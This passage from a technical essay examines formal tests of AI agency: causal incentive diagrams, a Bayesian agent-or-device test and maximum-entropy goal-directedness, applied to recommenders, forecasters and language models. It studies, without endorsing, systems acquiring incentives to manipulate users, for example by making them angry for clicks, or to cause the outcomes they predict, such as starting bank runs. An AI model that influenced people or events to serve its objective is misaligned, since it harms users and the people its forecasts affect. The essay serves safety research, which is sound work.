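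Christiano's objection concerned a way of reading incentives off a graph that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, made precise. Their central concept is the *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has such an incentive on a variable $X$ if controlling $X$ would be useful to it and its decision can in fact influence $X$. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

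$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U].$$

Here $U$ is the utility the agent gets from its usual decision. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility it would get from the same decision if only $X$ changed, to the value it would have under another decision $d$.

The main example is a program that recommends posts to a user and gets utility from clicks. Some invented numbers illustrate the formula. An inflammatory post makes the user angry, and an angry user clicks on it 30% of the time, whereas a calm user would click on it 10% of the time. A neutral post leaves the user calm and gets a click 20% of the time, so the program does best by showing the inflammatory post. If the program still showed that post but the user had the calm opinion they would have had after the neutral one, the click rate would fall from 30% to 10%. The program therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

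Everitt and colleagues proved that, in a graph with one decision, such an incentive on $X$ is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. When such a path exists, whether the incentive is present depends on the model's actual probabilities and utilities.

To remove the incentive to influence the user's opinion, they proposed rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of real clicks. In the new graph, no path runs from the decision through the influenced opinion to the utility. With the numbers above, the model predicts 10% for the inflammatory post and 20% for the neutral one, so the program shows the neutral post.

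This works only if the click predictor describes the original user. Developers usually train such predictors on logs of past behaviour, and the people in those logs had already reacted to the posts they saw. A predictor trained on these logs might give the inflammatory post a 30% chance of a click, and the program would go back to making users angry. The graph would be unchanged, with no path through the user's opinion.

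Kenton and colleagues added mechanism variables to show what goes wrong. Let $H_2$ be the user's opinion after seeing a post, $U$ the predicted clicks and $D$ the recommendation. If people began to react differently to posts, the logs would change, the click predictor would change with them, and the program would learn a different policy. This gives the chain $\tilde{H}_2 \to \tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$. The program adapts to how its recommendations influence people, which the original graph does not show. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the predictor must not learn the effect of earlier posts, and suggested training it to predict clicks on each post as if the user had seen only that post. Kenton and colleagues concluded more generally that this kind of incentive analysis is reliable only if no mechanism apart from the agents' decision rules responds to other mechanisms.

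Under the causal definition, the click predictor is not an agent. Its mechanism responds to how people react, but the predicted clicks have no children in the graph, so there are no links to cut when testing the second condition for a terminal edge. The response therefore remains, and the edge is not terminal. The click predictor and the critic do much the same job, since both learn from data to predict a number, but the critic's graph includes its prediction error, while the recommender's graph omits the error that the click predictor was trained to reduce.

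### A forecaster that affects nothing it predicts

A simpler case lets us check this explanation step by step. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) includes a graph of an ordinary question-answering system, whose answers do not affect which answers are correct. The bank forecaster fits this graph if its forecasts stay sealed until the year is over. Kenton and colleagues did not analyse such a case, but their two conditions apply to it directly.

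Let the context $C$ be the state of the bank, either weak or sound. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The prediction $D$ is the forecast probability of failure, in steps of ten percentage points, and the score is $U = -(Y - D)^2$. The context affects both the outcome and the forecast, and these two determine the score. The forecast does not affect the outcome, so the causal diagram has no arrow from $D$ to $Y$.

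Weak banks fail with probability 0.8 and sound ones with probability 0.1. If a bank's true chance of failure is $p$, a forecast of $d$ earns an average score of

$$-p(1-p) - (p-d)^2,$$

which is highest when $d = p$. To begin with, count the creation process as part of the system, so that $\tilde{D}$ is whatever rule training produces. The table shows the ideal result of training under different conditions.

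| Change before training | Forecast for a weak bank | Forecast for a sound bank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% |
| Score reversed, so that it rewards error | 0% | 100% |
| Weak banks fail only 30% of the time | 30% | 10% |
| Score always 0 | untrained | untrained |
| Score always 1 | untrained | untrained |
| Score always 0 and weak banks fail only 30% of the time | untrained | untrained |

"Untrained" means the forecast the network gave before training. When the score is constant, no adjustment to the weights improves it, so training by small improvements leaves the weights unchanged.

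Reversing the score changes the learned rule, so there is an edge $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$. The score has no children, so there is nothing to cut and the response remains, which meets the first condition for a terminal edge. To test the second condition, the researcher cuts the forecast off from its effects. The forecast's only child is the score, so the researcher can compare only scores that ignore both the forecast and the outcome, such as "always 0" and "always 1". The learned rule is the same under both, so the response disappears, which meets the second condition and makes the edge terminal.

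The learned rule also responds to the failure rate of weak banks, which gives an edge $\tilde{Y} \to \tilde{D}$. This edge fails the first condition, because changing the failure rate no longer changes the rule once the score doesn't depend on the outcome. The outcome affects the rule only through the score, much as the ice mattered to the mouse only because of the cheese. There is no edge from the mechanism of $C$, because the best forecast for a weak bank is the same regardless of how common weak banks are.

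The algorithm therefore labels the forecast a decision and the score its utility. The sealed forecaster, together with its training, is an agent, even though it does not influence any bank.

#### Leaving out the score

Now suppose the modeller draws only the context, the outcome and the forecast. Training still produces a different rule when the failure rate changes, so the edge $\tilde{Y} \to \tilde{D}$ remains. This time the edge meets the first condition, because the outcome has no children in the graph. But the forecast has no children either, so cutting it off from its effects changes nothing, and the rule still changes with the failure rate. The edge therefore fails the second condition, so the forecast is not a decision and the graph contains no agent. In this graph, the forecaster resembles the mouse whose legs turn toward the smell of cheese by reflex.

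Kenton and colleagues say that if a modeller leaves out a utility but keeps its parents, the algorithm will label those parents as utilities. This doesn't hold for the sealed forecaster. The outcome is a parent of the missing score, but the forecast can't influence the outcome, so the algorithm can't detect that the forecaster responds to it for a purpose. In the thermometer example, by contrast, the algorithm found an agent whichever variable the modeller left out.

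There is a reasonable case for either graph. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables they know how to measure and change, and a developer can do both with a training score. But someone who examines the forecaster after its release will find questions, forecasts and outcomes, and may find that no one is computing a score.

#### Freezing the network

If the system is only the trained network, with its weights frozen, $\tilde{D}$ is fixed. Reversing the score or changing the failure rate leaves the forecasts at 80% and 10%. No edge leads into $\tilde{D}$, so the network is not an agent whichever variables the modeller includes.

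The score can still help predict what the frozen network does. Everitt and colleagues (2019) call the utility of such a system "a kind of fiction" because it no longer receives any reward, but they point out that it still acts as if it were optimising the reward it had in training. Similarly, a question-answering system trained on labels that its answers couldn't affect will keep answering as if those answers had no effect, even after people start to act on them. If the newspaper began printing the forecasts, the frozen forecaster would still give 80% for a weak bank.

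### Telling a frozen language model about a change

A frozen language model is harder to classify than the frozen forecaster because people can tell it things. If a user adds a notice to the prompt saying that forecasts will earn points for being wrong, the model's forecast for a weak bank might drop from 80% to 0%. The weights stay the same, but whether the model's decision rule has changed depends on how one describes the prompt.

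On one reading, the prompt is an observation. The model's rule is a function $f(n, q)$, fixed by the weights, that takes a notice $n$ and a question $q$ and returns a forecast. A new notice changes the forecast, as a new question does, but it doesn't change the rule. The model therefore does not adapt in the sense the definition requires, so it is not an agent.

On the other reading, the notice is how the researcher tells the system about a change. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people would usually change their behaviour if "suitably informed" about new consequences, and they mention natural language as an easy way to inform people. If a language model may be informed in the same way, its rule is how it answers questions given what it has been told, $f_n(q)$, and the new notice replaces one rule with another. If the researcher has actually reversed the score, an edge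 now runs from the score's mechanism to the model's rule. The edge is terminal if the model also stops responding to such changes once the researcher tells it that its forecasts no longer affect the score.

The two readings describe the same network. $f(n, q)$ is one rule with two inputs, while $f_n(q)$ is a family of rules from which the notice selects one. The readings differ on when the model settles on its policy. If it did so in training, the notice came too late to change the policy and is a post-policy intervention in the terms of *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). If the model settles on a policy each time it reads a prompt, the notice is a pre-policy intervention. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows some agents to see a change before choosing while others do not. That would cover a case in which the model has read the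 notice and the newspaper's readers have not, but whoever applies the framework must specify which agents see which changes before choosing.

A researcher can vary the notice separately from the score to see which one affects the forecasts. A frozen model's forecasts stay the same if the score is reversed without notice, but they may change if the model is falsely told that the score is reversed. A false notice can fool a person too, but a person who keeps seeing their own results can eventually work out the truth. A frozen model can do so only if the results appear in its prompt.

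The edge in the second reading therefore exists only because the researcher's way of changing the score includes announcing it. The definition permits this, but the discovery algorithm returns an error if the modeller represents an accurate notice as a separate, ordinary variable. The notice would depend directly on both its own mechanism and the score's, and the algorithm allows each ordinary variable only one mechanism parent. The modeller has to choose one of the readings before the algorithm can run.

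In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) show the prompt as an observation in their graph of a chat, but in their tests they treat a changed prompt as an intervention and ask whether the model adapts its policy. They were studying intention. Under their behavioural definition, roughly, a system intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour when that outcome is guaranteed to happen anyway.

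The researchers demonstrated the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. In one conversation, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

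In another demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have shifted it from being helpful to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. Prompts are generally difficult to use as interventions because a sentence meant to change one fact may also change how the model interprets everything else. The researchers also acknowledge that it is unclear how far the terms "agent" and "policy" apply to language models.

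The second reading is closer to how people use these models, and it allows experiments on frozen models. Miehling and colleagues made a similar choice when they counted changes within a conversation as adaptation. But a change in the output is weak evidence of a goal. The notice about the reversed score contains no information about the bank, so a model whose forecasts depended only on the bank's prospects would still answer 80%. A model that answers 0% might be pursuing the announced score, or it might be continuing the text as a person who had read the notice would.

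### The path through the outcome

The sealed forecaster is an epistemic system if its training has worked as intended, because only the bank's condition and the failure rates shape its forecasts. It still counts as an agent under the definition when its training and score are included. A forecaster that learned to start bank runs to make its forecasts come true would also be an agent, with the same score as its utility. Both would respond to a reversed score during training, but only while their forecasts affected the score. Neither would be an agent if its network were frozen. The definition therefore does not distinguish epistemic from instrumental systems in this case.

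In the causal graph, the sealed forecast affects the score directly, and no path runs from the forecast through the bank's fate to the score. The outcome would be the same under any other forecast $d$, so $Y_d = Y$ and the two expected utilities in the formula for instrumental control incentives are equal. The forecaster therefore has no incentive to control what happens to the bank. If the newspaper prints the forecasts during training and depositors react to them, the graph contains a path $D \to Y \to U$, and the forecaster could have an incentive to influence the outcome.

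Everitt and colleagues give an example that shows why the path has to start at the prediction. A university uses a model to predict new students' grades, and the model's utility is its accuracy. The model would be more accurate if it could set the grades, since it could then make them perfectly predictable. Everitt and colleagues call this a positive *value of control*. But in their graph the prediction has no effect on the grades, so the model has no instrumental control incentive on them. Similarly, a sealed bank forecaster would score better if it could control which banks failed, but it has no means of doing so.

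Other formal concepts have the same limit. Ward and colleagues first define intention in terms of what the agent believes and wants. Under that definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. MacDermott and colleagues proved that their measure of goal-directedness is zero for any utility that the system can't affect.

A missing path is more informative than a present one. If the graph is accurate and has no path through the bank's fate, even a perfectly optimised forecaster has no incentive to influence the bank. If there is a path, the forecaster may still be honest, because the path describes what training could reward, not what the network has learned. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

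For a real forecaster, the missing path is also only as reliable as the training data. Suppose the developer seals every forecast but trains the forecaster on bank failures from years when the newspaper printed an earlier version's forecasts. Those forecasts affected which banks failed, so the new version learns failure rates that depend partly on the old version's rule. The sealed forecaster's graph would still have no path from forecast to outcome, just as the redesigned recommender's graph had no path through the user's opinion.

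## Classifying predictors from recorded behaviour: the Bayesian agent-or-device test

The causal definition requires experiments, which a bank regulator with only last year's forecasts can't run. In 2018, Orseau and colleagues proposed a test that needs only such records. The researcher calculates how probable the recorded outputs would be if the system were a device, described directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and how probable they would be if it were an agent pursuing a goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent. Following Dennett, Orseau and colleagues treat this probability as subjective, because it depends on which devices and goals the observer considers and how plausible the observer finds them beforehand.

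### The two likelihoods

The researcher first lists possible devices and gives each device $d$ a prior weight $w_d$. Each device assigns a probability to the recorded outputs $y$ given the inputs $x$, and the weighted average is the device likelihood:

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d \, d(y \mid x).$$

In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues sorted the inputs into contexts. A device had a fixed but unknown probability of giving each output in each context. If every set of probabilities is equally plausible beforehand, the average works out to

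$$M_d = \prod_c \frac{(A-1)! \, \prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c + A - 1)!},$$

where $A$ is the number of possible outputs, $T_c$ is the number of visits to context $c$, and $T_{c,i}$ is how often the system gave output $i$ there. With two possible outputs and ten visits, this makes every count from 0 to 10 equally likely in advance, so ten identical answers have a likelihood of 1/11.

For the agent side, the researcher needs a list of goals and a description of the environment, meaning how actions lead to results. For each goal $u$, the researcher works out which actions are best at each step. Real agents make mistakes, so the agent takes a best action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other action with probability $\epsilon$. Averaging over every error rate $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 gives

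$$\pi_u = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}} \prod_{k=1}^{T} \frac{1}{m_k}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $T^+$ is the number of steps at which the system took a best action. If the action at step $k$ was a best one, $m_k$ is the number of best actions available, and otherwise it is the number of other actions. The agent likelihood $M_g$ is the weighted average of $\pi_u$ over the listed goals. Devices and agents as groups each start with a probability of one half, so

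$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{log}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

### The gridworld runs

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. The triangle could move up, down, left or right. A device could use only the triangle's last move and what was directly in front of it, such as a wall or a red balloon, which gives 24 contexts. An agent aimed to reach one of the balloons, and the researchers calculated its best moves from the full map.

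The table gives negative log likelihoods, using natural logarithms. A lower number means a better explanation, and an explanation that scores 1 lower makes the recorded behaviour about 2.7 times as probable.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
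| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

These verdicts match what most people would say on seeing the paths. For example, the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains the wall-following run without any goal, even though one could also describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls. (The paper's posterior for this run implies a gap of 17.24, while the likelihoods differ by 25.46, but the verdict is "device" either way.) The roundabout path to the blue balloon still counts as agent-like because the balloon was hard to reach and a purely reactive rule would rarely get there.

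The random run shows that the test can strongly favour a poor explanation, because it compares only two. A description on which each move is an independent random pick from four would have a negative log likelihood of $100 \ln 4 \approx 138.6$, better than either explanation in the table, but the test still gives "device" a probability of 92%.

In another run, the triangle set off for one balloon and then changed course for the green one. Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent model in which the goal can switch at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. The agent explanation then scored 30.30 against 64.49 for the device. With a single fixed goal it scored 92.14, so the verdict would have been "device". The verdict therefore depends heavily on what kinds of agent the observer considers possible.

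The experimenters could choose the triangle's moves, so these runs check the formulas against human judgement on simple paths. They don't show how the test would classify a trained network.

### A forecaster with two answers

Orseau and colleagues' formulas are easy to apply to a small predictor, though they did not apply the test to one themselves. Suppose a cruder version of the bank forecaster answers only "fail" or "survive" for ten weak banks and ten sound ones. Suppose also that weak banks fail 70% of the time and sound banks survive 70% of the time. The only goal on the list is to be right as often as possible, so the best answer is always the more likely outcome.

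If the forecaster always names the likelier outcome, the device likelihood is $1/11$ for each kind of bank, or $1/121$ in total. The agent likelihood is $1/21$, since all 20 answers were best. The probability of "agent" is therefore

$$\frac{1/21}{1/21 + 1/121} = \frac{121}{142} \approx 0.85.$$

If a forecaster instead samples its answers at the true rates, and the sample matches those rates exactly, it names the likelier outcome seven times out of ten for each kind of bank. The device likelihood is then $1/1{,}742{,}400$ and the agent likelihood is $1/813{,}960$, so the probability that the forecaster is an agent is 0.68. The test classifies both forecasters as agents, although neither chooses its answers based on how they will affect the banks.

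The verdict also gets stronger as the forecaster covers more kinds of bank. With $k$ contexts and $n$ visits to each, a forecaster that always names the more likely outcome has a device likelihood of $(n+1)^{-k}$ and an agent likelihood of $1/(kn+1)$. The device likelihood shrinks exponentially with $k$, while the agent likelihood shrinks only roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the log.

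| Contexts, with ten visits each | Device likelihood | Agent likelihood | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/11 | 1/11 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/121 | 1/21 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1/1,331 | 1/31 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1/161,051 | 1/51 | 0.9997 |

The forecaster uses the same rule in every row. Knowing about more kinds of bank is enough for the test to classify it as an agent with near certainty.

When there are only two outputs, a forecaster that always names the *less* likely outcome also gets the same agent likelihood of $1/21$ for the goal of being right, because the formula allows any error rate up to 100%. The 0.85 therefore means only that the answers consistently match the goal or consistently oppose it. This matters less with four possible moves, as in the maze, because a system can miss its goal in several ways and the formula spreads the probability over them.

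### The free environment

The agent explanation does so well here partly because the researcher supplied it with facts about banks. Assuming that the forecaster wants to be right isn't enough to predict its answer about a weak bank. The prediction also requires knowing that weak banks usually fail, a fact the researcher used when working out the best answers. A device in the original mixture isn't given this fact, so it has to learn the answer for each kind of bank from the log.

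A fairer comparison adds the rule "name the likelier outcome" to the list of devices, with an unknown error rate and the same access to the facts as the agent. The rule's likelihood is $1/21$, equal to the agent's. If the rule gets half the weight among devices, the probability of "agent" drops from 0.85 to 0.63, and that probability cannot exceed two thirds however many contexts the forecaster covers. If the rule has weight $w$, the ceiling is $1/(1+w)$, so the ceiling depends on how plausible the rule seemed beforehand. If the rule is the only device on the list, the probability of "agent" is always 0.50.

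Suppose instead that the researcher does not know which outcome is likelier for each kind of bank, and so averages the agent likelihood over all four possibilities. That likelihood falls from $1/21$ to about $1/42$, and the probability of "agent" falls to 0.74. The probability stays above one half because the original devices are also disadvantaged by having a separate error rate for each context, so evidence that the forecaster is consistent in one context does not carry over to the others.

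A fairer set of devices would be lookup tables that share one error rate. Each possible world has exactly one table that gives the likelier outcome everywhere, so averaging over the worlds is the same calculation as averaging over the tables, and the test returns 0.50 for every possible log. For this forecaster, an agent that wants to be right in an unknown world is the same hypothesis as a lookup table that sometimes errs.

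### Language models, oracles and world models

A language model has a much larger set of outputs, and hardly any long passage of text occurs twice. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 words or word pieces, and the log contains 1,000 outputs, each from a new context. A device that treats every context separately can't learn from earlier outputs, so it gives each output a probability of 1/50,000. Its negative log likelihood is $1000 \ln 50{,}000 \approx 10{,}820$. If the model always gave the most likely next word, the negative log likelihood for an agent with that goal would be only $\ln 1001 \approx 6.9$. Even if the model gave the most likely word just 60% of the time, the agent's value would be about 5,000. Either way, the formulas classify the model as an agent with near certainty.

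To get this result, the researcher has to know the likeliest next word in each of the 1,000 contexts, which in practice would mean asking another language model. If the agent explanation has to pay for this, with every word equally likely to be the best one in each context, the probability of each output is

$$\frac{1-\epsilon}{A} + \frac{A-1}{A}\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{A-1} = \frac{1}{A}.$$

This equals the device's 1/50,000, so the agent's whole advantage disappears, whatever its error rate. It came entirely from the free environment.

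Orseau and colleagues remark that AlphaGo's goal is much shorter to state than its weights. The same could be said of a language model and "it wants to predict the next word", but a description of an agent must also include its environment. In Go, the environment consists of the rules of the game, which fit on a page and add little to the description. The environment of a language model is everything that affects what people write, and no similarly short set of rules describes it.

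One could also rewrite AlphaGo's goal as a device rule, "play the move most likely to lead to a win", but this rule refers to the move's effect, while "give the most likely next word" doesn't refer to any effect of giving the word. This is the difference between an instrumental and an epistemic system. The test doesn't take it into account because it compares descriptions only by how well they fit the log and how much prior weight they have.

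For an oracle, the test is more useful for comparing particular goals than for deciding whether there is a goal at all. In the two-answer example, suppose the regulator suspects that the forecaster wants banks to fail, and that always answering "fail" would best serve this goal. A forecaster that answered "fail" for ten weak banks and "survive" for ten sound ones took the best action for this goal only half the time. The agent likelihood is 1/3,879,876, and if this is the only goal on the list, the probability of "agent" is about 0.00003, so the record is strong evidence against the goal as stated.

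A log of a predictor's behaviour is no evidence against a goal that would have produced the same log. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises this as a general difficulty for behavioural measures, which struggle to distinguish a goal from the same goal with an extra condition. For example, if nobody acted on any forecast in the log, the log is equally likely under "be right" and "be right until people start acting on the forecasts", so only the prior can favour one over the other.

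Letting the agent explanation take its environment as given becomes circular when the system being classified is a world model. A world model of the maze would take the triangle's position and move as input and output its next position. To say what an agent that "wants to predict the next position" would output, the researcher needs to know how the maze works, which is what the world model is supposed to represent. Once the researcher knows that, "output the next position" is a complete device rule, and adding a desire to be right doesn't improve the explanation.

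### Priors over all possible programs

The examples so far use a short, hand-picked list of devices. Orseau and colleagues also considered putting every computable device on the list, using a *universal prior*. Each device gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of its shortest program on some reference computer, so each additional bit halves the weight. Given enough data, the weighted mixture of devices will predict almost as well as the best program for the system.

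A universal prior limits the odds in favour of "agent". It includes an interpreter program that takes a goal and an environment, calculates the best action and outputs it, so any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding this interpreter. If the addition takes $c$ bits, the device likelihood is at least $2^{-c}$ times the agent likelihood, and the odds can never exceed $2^c$ to 1, or about a thousand to one for $c = 10$. A realistic interpreter would be longer, and $c$ must also cover the environment if the agent's description length still excludes it. But $c$ does not depend on the length of the log, so more data can't keep increasing the odds as it did for the two-answer forecaster.

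A long log may even favour devices. The agents in this test make their mistakes at random, while a universal set of devices includes programs that reproduce the mistakes exactly. For example, a system with two possible outputs might err on 10% of steps, in a regular pattern. Treating the errors as noise adds about 0.47 bits per step to the agent explanation, or roughly 4,700 bits over 10,000 steps. If a 500-bit rule describes the pattern, a device made of the interpreter plus this rule will become more probable than the agent once the log is long enough. Almost any real system with regular flaws, including most people, would eventually count as a device.

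Extending the universal prior to goals, which Orseau and colleagues also suggested, leads to the opposite difficulty. Simon McGregor, who worked on the 2018 test, later proved with timorl and Virgo that every deterministic system is the uniquely best one for some combination of goal and environment (*Formalising the intentional stance 1*, 2024). The simplest construction is a world where any other behaviour permanently ruins the system's chance of success. For example, a stone that falls in a parabola would be an ideal agent in a world where every other path meant failure.

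McGregor and colleagues call this a sort of "no-go theorem" and cite the 2018 test as an approach that would have to overcome it. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), goes further and questions whether agents and non-agents can in principle be told apart in this way. The gridworld test avoids the theorem by allowing only four goals in one known maze, so its verdicts depend on that choice. A prior that favours simple goals and environments could play a similar role, since an environment that penalises everything except one exact sequence takes as long to describe as the sequence itself. McGregor and colleagues admit that such attributions would rarely be useful and that their framework cannot rank attributions from better to worse. The Bayesian test can, but the quality of its ranking depends on the prior.

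The universal prior also can't be computed. Orseau and colleagues therefore discuss the *speed prior*, which penalises a program for its running time as well as its length. The interpreter then helps devices much less, because a device that plans ahead is penalised for the time it spends planning. The agent side still avoids this penalty because its planning is done through the Bellman equation, the standard method of calculating the best action now from the value of what can follow. Any slow device that can be recast as an agent avoids the penalty too, and everything may then look like an agent.

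Their remedy is to lower the weight of a goal of length $\ell(u)$ from $2^{-\ell(u)}$ to $2^{-2\ell(u)}$. For a 20-bit goal, this changes the weight from about one in a million to one in a trillion. But the added penalty depends only on the length of the goal, so it stays small for a predictor, whose goal is short even when its environment is enormous. In the language model example, the added penalty for a 20-bit goal would be about 14 in natural-log units, while the agent explanation's advantage is over 10,000 when the model always gives the most likely word.

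### Few behaviours and lucky fits

Kenton and colleagues describe the 2018 test as based on compression, since it defines an agent as a system whose behaviour can be summarised briefly by a goal. One of their two objections is that if a system has very few possible behaviours, its behaviour can't be compressed because the description is already very short. Their example is a mouse that only chooses between left and right.

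The formulas support their conclusion about this case. With one context, two outputs and one best action, the device and agent likelihoods are equal for any log, so the probability of "agent" stays at exactly one half. A defender of the test could reply that this is the right answer for somebody who has only watched a mouse go right ten times, because the log doesn't show whether the mouse wants the cheese. That is fair, but the defender then concedes that intervention can settle a question that recorded behaviour can't, since moving the cheese would settle it quickly. Waiting for more varied behaviour wouldn't always help either, because the forecaster's probability of "agent" rose with the number of contexts for reasons unrelated to having a goal.

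Their other objection is that the test considers only what a system actually does, so it may wrongly count an accidentally optimal system as an agent. Their example, the rock in the pipe, is not a very good one. "It stays the same size" is at least as short as "it wants to block the pipe", so a sensible prior would not favour the agent explanation. That explanation would also predict the rock's size badly if the log covered several pipes of different widths.

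The objection has more force for complicated behaviour. Suppose a table stores an expert Go player's moves in a vast number of positions. The table and the player would produce the same log in those positions, so the test must classify them the same way, even though only the player would change tactics if the rules changed. Orseau and colleagues would probably accept this result, since they think a purely reactive network can invite the intentional stance. Whether the result is an error depends on the purpose of the test. The description "it wants to win" works equally well for the table if the regulator only wants to predict the system under unchanged conditions. To predict what the system will do when its outputs start to have new effects, the regulator needs a log that includes some occasions when that happened.

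### Later work on neural networks

The closest later work on trained networks is by Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They kept the comparison of two explanations but replaced the explicit formulas with a trained classifier. Imagine flipping a coin. On heads, the researcher invents a random reward function and finds a policy that is best for it. On tails, the researcher picks a policy at random. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi_0$ is

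$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{solved for a reward})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{picked at random})} = \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of heads given the policy. A classifier can learn to estimate $p$ from examples, so nobody has to add up all possible goals. Xu and Rivera also used a version that compares policies trained on sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, with policies trained on dense ones. Their idea was that sparse rewards require a system to look further ahead.

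Random policies replace devices here, which makes it much easier for a system to score as an agent. A randomly chosen policy would almost never follow a simple rule such as keeping to the walls, so a high score may only mean that the behaviour is far from random. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that random policies only roughly approximate the original device mixture, which they call more elegant.

The first test of the method used 10,000 small artificial decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. The classifier could partly tell solved policies from random ones, mainly because solved policies were less likely to stay in the same state forever and tended to reach states with more options. It could not reliably tell policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense rewards.

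The results were inconclusive in Taxi, a simple simulated game in which a program learns to pick up and deliver passengers. Classifiers could separate the policies they had been trained to separate, but their ratings of new policies were hard to interpret. The classifiers grouped policies trained on the game's own, fairly sparse reward with the dense-reward policies. They did so even more strongly with policies that the researchers had altered at random to stay put less often.

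For the language model experiment, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on a set of school mathematics problems. One version learned from its errors on every token (a word or piece of a word), and another from its error on a single token in each text. They then trained a classifier to identify the version from the network's internal activity. On models trained on a different mathematics dataset, the classifier rated the one-token models as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token models and then the all-token models.

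This is decent evidence that the training method leaves a detectable trace that carries over to another dataset, but weak evidence about goals. All of these models were trained to predict text, and learning from fewer tokens doesn't by itself give a predictor a reason to influence anything. The experiment also relies on the sparse-dense distinction that the classifiers failed to detect in the small decision problems, where the researchers knew which rewards had produced each policy. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* criticises the work for equating sparsity with goal-directedness.

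*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) tests the intentional stance for beliefs rather than desires. It infers a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and checks whether this predicts the model's answers to new prompts. The inferred belief does predict the answers of highly capable models, and more capable models are generally more predictable in this way. An epistemic system would also have beliefs, so this result is compatible with a language model that has no goals.

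## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour: intentional-stance criteria

The result of the Bayesian test depends on which devices the researcher puts on the list. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the list by measuring how much better a supposed goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing would. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It quantifies Dennett's test of whether attributing a goal to a system helps an observer predict its behaviour. Each score is for a particular goal, so a system can score high for one goal and zero for another.

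### The calculation in four steps

In the main example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

The researcher first chooses a decision variable, the mouse's move, and a target variable, whether the mouse gets the cheese. An ordinary causal graph without mechanism variables is enough. The researcher then hypothesises a utility function for the mouse, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

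The second step is to work out how a mouse with this goal would behave. Such a mouse need not be perfect, so the researcher considers every average utility it could attain, from −1 to +1. For each one, the researcher finds the most random policy that attains it, meaning the policy with the highest entropy. This policy reflects how well the mouse does and assumes as little as possible about anything else. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

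$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])},$$

where $s$ is what the mouse sees, $d$ is its move and $\beta$ is a "rationality parameter". At $\beta = 0$ the moves are random. Larger values favour the better move more strongly, and negative values favour the worse one.

Third, the researcher picks the $\beta$ that best predicts the mouse's actual moves, as measured by their average log probability. The best value here is $\beta = \ln 2$, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and gives an average log probability of −0.50.

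The last step is to subtract what chance achieves. A coin flip gives each move a log probability of $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$ nats. The general formula is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_D \left( \ln \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \ln \frac{1}{|D|} \right) \right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's real policy, $\Pi_U$ is the set of policies from the second step, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before decision $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of options. A score of 0.19 nats means that a typical move is about 1.2 times as probable given the goal as it is by chance.

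### Bounds and other properties

MEG is never negative, because random guessing is always one of the available predictions. Its maximum is $\sum_D \ln |D|$, which a system reaches if each decision has a single best action and the system always takes it. A mouse that never misses the cheese therefore scores $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Ten such choices would allow a score of 6.93, so a higher score may only reflect a bigger problem.

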